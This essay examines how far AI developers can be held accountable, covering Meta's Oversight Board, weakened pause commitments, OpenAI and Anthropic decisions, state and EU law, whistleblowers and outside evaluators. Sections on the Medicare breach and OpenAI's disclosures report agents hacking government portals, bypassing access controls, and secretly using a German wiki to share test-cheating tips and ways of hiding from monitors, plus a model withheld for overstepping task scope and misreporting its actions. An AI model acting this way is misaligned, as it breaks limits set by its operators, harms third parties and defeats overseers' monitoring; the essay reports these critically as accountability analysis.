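Meta has given an outside body some binding power, though not over AI development. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews decisions about what people can post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has promised to restore or remove posts as the board decides, unless doing so would break the law. It funds the board through an irrevocable trust, starting with $130 million in 2019. Meta chose the board's first four co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members.

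The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and told it to reconsider within six months. Facebook then set a limit of two years, so an outside body had made the company justify and change one of its most important decisions about a user.

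The board has much less power over the rules themselves. It can recommend changes, which Meta must respond to but can refuse. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board first. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily, but it could not reverse the changes, which affected far more posts than it could review.

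The same limit applies to AI. In 2024 the board ruled on sexually explicit AI-generated images of two public figures, because people had posted them on Meta's platforms. The board has no authority over how Meta trains its models, which tests they must pass or when the company releases them. In the power-grid case, the board could not have prevented the release of the model that helped cause the blackout, though it could rule on a post about the blackout.

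Google refused to give up control of a technology central to its future business, while Meta gave up control over individual posts, almost none of which affect its profits. Both choices are consistent with companies giving up power only over decisions that have little effect on profits. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to ask how much any supposedly independent body's most expensive decision could cost the company. The Oversight Board's might lose Meta a famous user, while a decision to halt a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars.

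The Oversight Board at least makes it harder for Meta to argue that binding outside review is impractical. Meta could set up a similar board for model releases, with independent funding and a duty to publish the reasons for its decisions. This board would need technical staff, access to test results before a release, and much faster procedures. The Oversight Board normally has up to 90 days to reach a decision, about three times the lead over rivals in the power-grid case.

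## Track record: what past conduct shows

Someone with the power to halt a release may never use it. The best available evidence of what a company would do is its track record, meaning the past conduct that helps predict its future conduct.

An act is informative only if trustworthy and untrustworthy companies would probably have acted differently. Almost any company would publish a page about its commitment to safety, so the page is poor evidence. Giving up a large contract is better evidence because it is a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy company would find too expensive to imitate. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague for anyone to catch a company breaking it, so promises are more informative when they are specific and outsiders can check whether the company kept them.

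### How far one act should change an opinion

Suppose you think a company is as likely to be trustworthy as not. It promises to publish a safety report with its next model, and does so. Keeping this promise is easy, so many untrustworthy companies would do it too. If 90% of trustworthy companies and 60% of untrustworthy ones would keep it, then out of 100 companies of each kind, 90 trustworthy ones and 60 untrustworthy ones would publish the report. Trustworthy companies would make up 90 of those 150, or 60%, so your confidence in this company should rise from 50% to 60%.

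Suppose the company had instead promised to withhold any model that failed certain tests, and then withheld one for six months. Say 80% of trustworthy companies would do this but only 10% of untrustworthy ones. Given 100 companies of each kind, 90 would keep the promise and 80 of those would be trustworthy, so your confidence that the company is trustworthy should rise to 89%.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

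odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the act if trustworthy ÷ chance of the act if untrustworthy)

Keeping the easy promise multiplies the odds by 1.5, and keeping the hard one multiplies them by 8. We can calculate the effect of breaking each promise from the same numbers.

| Promise | Confidence if the company keeps it | Confidence if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 60% | 20% |
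| Costly | 89% | 18% |

Even a selfish company would usually keep a promise that requires little sacrifice. Keeping such a promise therefore earns a company little trust, but breaking it does about as much damage as breaking one that requires a large sacrifice.

Keeping six easy promises isn't necessarily better evidence of trustworthiness than keeping one hard promise. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each easy promise raises them about 11-fold, but this calculation is valid only if each promise is a separate test. A company that keeps easy promises for the good publicity will probably keep all six, so the later ones add little evidence.

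The percentages are invented, and people who disagree about a company often disagree about numbers like these. A cynic who thinks withholding a model is good marketing might say 40% of untrustworthy companies would do it. Withholding a model would then raise the cynic's confidence in the company only to 67%.

### Promises to pause

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. Several early frameworks contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reached a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Keeping such a promise could be very expensive, so doing so would be strong evidence that a developer is trustworthy.

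Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these commitments. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, but the wording of three of the frameworks supports their conclusion.

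| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | 2026: delay a model only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards | If one careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace |
| OpenAI | 2023: develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, is "high" or lower | 2025: put sufficient safeguards in place while developing a "critical" model, but possibly relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | A rival's release can change the overall level of risk |
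| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: adopt safeguards partly depending on whether other developers do | Safeguards do much less good if only some developers use them |

Meta wrote in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. It has since changed that wording. Axios reports the reviewers' verdict on Meta but doesn't give the new wording or Meta's reason for the change, so the case against Meta is harder to assess.

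Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism, partly because it had started the practice. It published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic wrote at the time that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

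The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him it was binding more than a dozen times.

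On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry but adds that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe.

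Neither promise would apply in the power-grid case. The company's rivals are a month behind, so it has no clear lead, and it knows little about their safeguards. The model might not count as "highly capable" either, because the danger comes from its skill at cyberattacks rather than at AI research. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category. Anthropic could still withhold the model, but releasing it would not break any promise.

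Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. It added that stopping the most capable state-backed hackers from stealing a model might be impossible without government help.

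These are serious reasons, and rivals' behaviour affects how much good a pause would do. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a pause commitment is meant to hold when competition makes it painful. When a company drops such a commitment because of competition, outsiders learn something useful about how it responds to rivals.

The timing also counts against Anthropic, because it dropped a requirement just when that requirement might have begun to apply. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic said its newest model had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped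 the requirement. It was not ignoring the danger, since it did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had separately promised.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the open change because using the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk its models added. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

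Candour makes Anthropic's descriptions of its plans easier to believe, but it doesn't make the plans safer. In April, the company clarified that it might pause even where it had not promised to. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Nothing Anthropic did could clearly break that commitment, because it could briefly consider a pause and then continue.

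### Missed promises on computing power and reporting

OpenAI's best-known missed promise dates from July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups, but that does not explain the shortfall in computing power.

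The pledge was less specific than it sounded. OpenAI never explained whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end. The 20% also referred to a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would come to only 2% of the new total. Since the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI could argue that it still has time. Nobody outside the company could check any of this, because OpenAI does not publish how it divides its computing power. The public learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked to a journalist.

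Google's best-known lapse was smaller. In 2023, it and other developers promised the White House that they would publish a report with each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and soon offered it to free users, but published no safety report until mid-April. That report was six pages long, and critics found it thin. A more detailed one appeared on April 28, 34 days after the release. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it publishes full reports when a model becomes generally available.

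Calling the model "experimental" did not reduce the risk, since the public could already use it. Publishing the report on time would also have taken little effort, at least if Google had finished its tests. Breaking a promise that is easy to keep normally counts against a developer, as the invented example showed, but a report that comes a month late is much better than none. The episode suggests that Google would launch a product before its paperwork was ready, but it gives little idea of whether Google would release a model that its tests had found dangerous.

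### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by February 27. The day before the deadline, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept, and the government carried out its threat.

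By the tests of cost, specificity and verification, this is the best evidence in any of the five companies' records. The contract was small for a company whose revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, but the label was a serious financial threat. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, later told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, and it had set two clear limits beforehand. The government, its opponent in the dispute, confirmed the refusal.

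The refusal also benefited Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and Anthropic might have lost staff who cared about the issue if it had given in. A company that cared only about its reputation and recruitment might therefore have refused too, though it would have been taking a large risk.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It said the agreement ruled out the same two uses, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after an outcry. Altman admitted the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". If the limits hold, OpenAI may have protected the public about as well as Anthropic did while losing much less. But because OpenAI has lost so little by keeping them, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would give up.

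People have also disputed how much restraint Anthropic showed, since it did not refuse military work in general. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again in the strikes on Iran that began the day after the deadline. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had once broadly prohibited military work, adding, "Boy oh boy has that changed". Anthropic's two limits will seem minor to someone who thinks AI companies should stay out of war altogether, but they are still good evidence that it keeps the limits it sets.

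Anthropic dropped its pause commitment when keeping it might have meant falling behind its rivals. Two days later, it refused terms that would have let the Pentagon do something the company thought was wrong. Together, these decisions suggest that people should trust Anthropic more to restrict what customers do with its models than to stop building them.

### Models held back

The closest public parallel to the power-grid case is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model's cyber capabilities were "critical", the highest level of danger in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face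 incident. Its *Path to Astra* explains that it held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28.

OpenAI released the model in early September, after concluding that it did reach the critical level. It limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had treated an inconclusive result as a reason to wait, which is what the public would want in the power-grid case. But it released the model only about four weeks after announcing the concern, and it had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. Outsiders could see the delay but could not tell whether the new safeguards were good enough.

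Later in September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of its task and how it reported its own actions.

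OpenAI cancelled the model when it badly needed revenue, so the decision probably hurt it financially. Releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November limited the loss to weeks rather than months. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a bad product and would have harmed OpenAI's own customers first. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will withhold a finished model, but it would be stronger evidence of good stewardship if the model had mainly endangered people who weren't its customers.

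In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September Amodei had changed his mind, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026,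 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic's six-week delay will slow dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, which he considers a slight underestimate. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A training run that starts in January can use what the company's researchers have learned since November, which recovers much of the lost time.

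A delay with little effect on safety could still be good evidence about Anthropic if it were expensive. But if Anthropic makes up most of the lost time, the delay may not have cost it much either. Other measures Amodei announced look more costly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment. That is about 2% of its workforce, though presumably a much larger share of its researchers. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which could cost it sales directly.

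Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Though shorter than a six-week delay, this wait could matter more because it would apply repeatedly as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate.

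The 14-day wait is admirably specific, but Anthropic describes it as an experiment, and outsiders can't see what its researchers do with a new model in the first two weeks. The same is true of the training delay. Both accounts come from the company itself, and they would be better evidence if Anthropic let an independent inspector check its computing records.

### Where a record misleads

Counting broken promises favours companies that promise little. For example, xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and said it would finish the policy within three months. It missed that deadline, and in July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, with no safety report. It published both the final policy and a report in August. These breaches are smaller than dropping a pause commitment only because xAI had committed to so little.

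It is fairer to compare what companies did when they faced similar dangers, whatever they had promised. A company's refusal to make promises can also be evidence against it, since a trustworthy company has less to fear from making them. But this evidence is weak, because an honest company might also refuse to promise something it doubted it could deliver.

Openness can distort the comparison as well. Suppose one company has ten safety failures in a year and discloses eight, while another has twenty and discloses three. Outsiders would think the first company was much worse, although it had half as many failures. In 2024 Anthropic published a list of times when it had not fully followed its own policy. Without that list, few people outside the company would have noticed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some others without basic techniques for getting the best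 performance out of a model.

Penalising such admissions would teach companies to hide their failures. But admitting minor failures is also an easy way to look honest, and only Anthropic assessed the risk from its failures, which it judged to be minimal. Failures that somebody else uncovers are more revealing. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and journalists exposed the missing computing power.

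The most serious difficulty with this evidence is that the stakes were much lower than in the decisions that matter most. A company that kept only the promises that cost it less than $1 billion would have a perfect record until a more expensive one came due. Anthropic has described something close to this pattern, saying that it had been able to introduce its current safeguards alone and at "reasonable costs", but that this might not be true of the safeguards that more capable models would need.

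In the earlier estimate, withholding a model for six months cost OpenAI $4 billion and Anthropic $7 billion. At the same rate, the four-week wait for Astra would have cost OpenAI about $600 million. Small delays are still useful practice, because a company that has never held back a model may not have the procedures to do it in a crisis. High stakes could also make some companies more careful. Managers who publish a report late because nobody seems likely to be hurt might behave differently if their tests suggested that thousands of people could die.

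Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop developing AI altogether if it came to believe nobody could build it safely. The company's past conduct doesn't show whether it would keep that promise. The old pause commitment at least set out some of the danger thresholds in advance, whereas this one depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe when they have the most to lose by stopping.

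## Accountability to people outside the company

Nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to its promise to stop if AI proves impossible to build safely. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. To hold a company accountable, a forum therefore needs information about what happened, the ability to judge it, and a sanction the company would want to avoid.

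Transparency only provides information. A company can publish 200 pages about a new model, but it is not accountable if nobody can question the people who wrote them or penalise a false claim. A sense of responsibility is not enough either. A chief executive who worries about blackouts may take his responsibility seriously, but he is accountable only if someone can demand an explanation and act on it.

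### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

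| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent hacks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
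| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information. He was angrier about the delay, which he said had been "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

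Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, and might never have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which reflects poor monitoring. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have spent some of them checking what the agent had taken, but it could have warned the Australians while it checked, and it should have done more than email a government's public inbox. The Australian government was at fault for the nine days after that.

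Australia could judge the incident at least in part, since it set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The visible sanction against OpenAI was embarrassment. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman. His government now plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

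The government itself faced more demanding scrutiny in parliament, where a senator asked for its correspondence and a minister released it. The resulting timeline shows what Australian officials did almost hour by hour, but it includes nothing about what OpenAI did between August 12 and September 10.

### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI has since become more open about such incidents. On September 16 it published six reports under a new disclosure framework, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By mid-October there were 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the incidents dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

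The reports disclose more than a company would need to if it only wanted good publicity. They describe an agent that bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. They also admit that the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, which suggests that OpenAI's own training may have rewarded the behaviour.

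But the framework followed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its agents had spent about two months using a German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

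Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases like the Hugging Face attack, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission did receive an incident report about the wiki. European law can require such reports, whereas a company faces no penalty for ignoring a letter from two legislators. But the Commission has not said when the report arrived, and the comparison is weaker if OpenAI sent it only after the story broke, as it may have.

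### State and European law

Three American states have passed similar safety laws for frontier AI developers. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still binds it.

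| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Annual audit |
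| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

All three state laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue over violations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws together a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

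The central duty in each state is to publish a safety framework and follow it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These are real gains, because a company that breaks its promises can now be sued, when before it risked only its reputation. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it at any time, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. When developers retreated from their pause commitments, they therefore also reduced what the law can require of them.

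The power-grid case reveals a more surprising gap. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
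- escapes the control of its developer or user

A model that helps a human hacker shut down a power grid, with the hacker directing each step, arguably does none of these. The New York and Illinois definitions are nearly the same. The European code treats help with large cyberattacks as a separate risk, so it would cover this case.

Even where a law applies, the company can release its model first and contest any violation later. California requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model, but no state official has to approve it. The state's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the $5 billion delay in the earlier example would cost as much as 5,000 violations. A fine of three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, enough to get a board's attention but less than a tenth of the cost of the delay.

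The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a "critical safety incident" in California. Three of the definition's four parts require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident.

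If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour deadline would have moved that date up to August 15. Neither deadline could have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach. The report would have gone to a Californian emergency office, which may share reports with state and federal bodies. The statute doesn't mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. Californians will get an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

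Regulators also need staff who can understand the reports they receive. California's attorney general is building an AI oversight programme with its own experts, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). New York's new office, within its Department of Financial Services, can write additional reporting rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That power could matter more than anything in the act's current text, because the office could fill gaps in the rules without waiting for the legislature.

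### OpenAI's two frameworks

A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. An early dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

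OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a lawyer at another advocacy group who had read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

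On May 28 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that California law requires. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If OpenAI now broke a promise made only in the older policy, it could argue that it had not violated its legal duty to follow the new framework. Misleading the public about the risks would still be illegal.

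The new policy is narrower in that it applies to models above the legal thresholds, mostly once OpenAI has released them, and covers internal use only in some cases. It is broader in that it includes manipulation, which the older policy does not track, and covers help with cyberattacks, so it would apply to the power-grid case. Both features match the European code, which the policy also has to satisfy.

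OpenAI may have had a good reason to separate the two. A company that faced a lawsuit over every ambitious commitment would soon stop making them, and an ambitious policy that outsiders can't enforce may be better than none. The timing doesn't prove that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute prompted the change. But anyone comparing developers by their published commitments now has to ask which commitments a court would enforce. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

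### The order against Claude Fable 5

The federal government can act much faster than any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to keep that model and the related Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

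The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the concern was a narrow one about a possible way around the model's safeguards, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

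This was a far stronger sanction than a $1 million fine, and if the government was right about the danger, it did what the public would want in the power-grid case. But it was a poor form of accountability, because Anthropic had not failed to meet any published standard and outsiders could not assess the government's reasons. Officials may have had to keep some of the evidence secret. However, the order came during the dispute over military uses of Claude, in which a court later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. Without published reasons, people can't tell whether the order was meant to protect the public or to punish the company.

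### Staff

The staff who run a test are the people most likely to know about a dangerous result. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not prevent them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

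The engineer in the power-grid case could rely on this law if she reasonably believed the danger was a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, which a blackout may not be. She could also rely on it if she reasonably believed the company had violated the statute, for example by not following its own safety framework. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist, though the public learned about the wiki and OpenAI's missing computing power from the press. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that relief is limited to injunctions and legal fees. Other Californian laws might give her more, but someone with $10 million in shares could reasonably worry about losing more than she could recover.

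A less noticed part of the statute may be more useful. It requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company, and to share those reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. This gives directors a source of information that managers don't control, which OpenAI's safety committee seems to have lacked before the Hugging Face attack. Three months is too long to wait when rivals are a month behind, but a board can ask to see reports on the day they arrive.

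Companies also have their own policies, such as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which invites staff to report AI safety concerns and treats retaliation as misconduct. Outsiders can't see how often staff use it, and the company's past gives them some reason for caution. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

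Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement. In March 2025 it won an emergency arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta called the book false and out of date. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month, and the publicity helped make the book a bestseller. But a test engineer who knows about the case might conclude that speaking publicly about Meta is risky. SB 53 would not have helped Wynn-Williams, because it protects reports to officials and superiors about catastrophic risk or violations of the statute, not public memoirs.

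### Outside evaluators

Independent experts can supply the judgment that regulators and the public lack, if a company gives them access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to review the breach. OpenAI set the terms and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. Their review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards.

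METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the simplest conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI’s discretion", so its staff have to consider how much criticism the company will tolerate. He wanted dozens of investigators who had no relationship to the company and could take as much time as they needed.

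The access has still produced useful criticism. METR reports that in October one of its employees and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator that only wanted to please the companies would not have published such findings, though nobody can know what an evaluator less dependent on them would have found.

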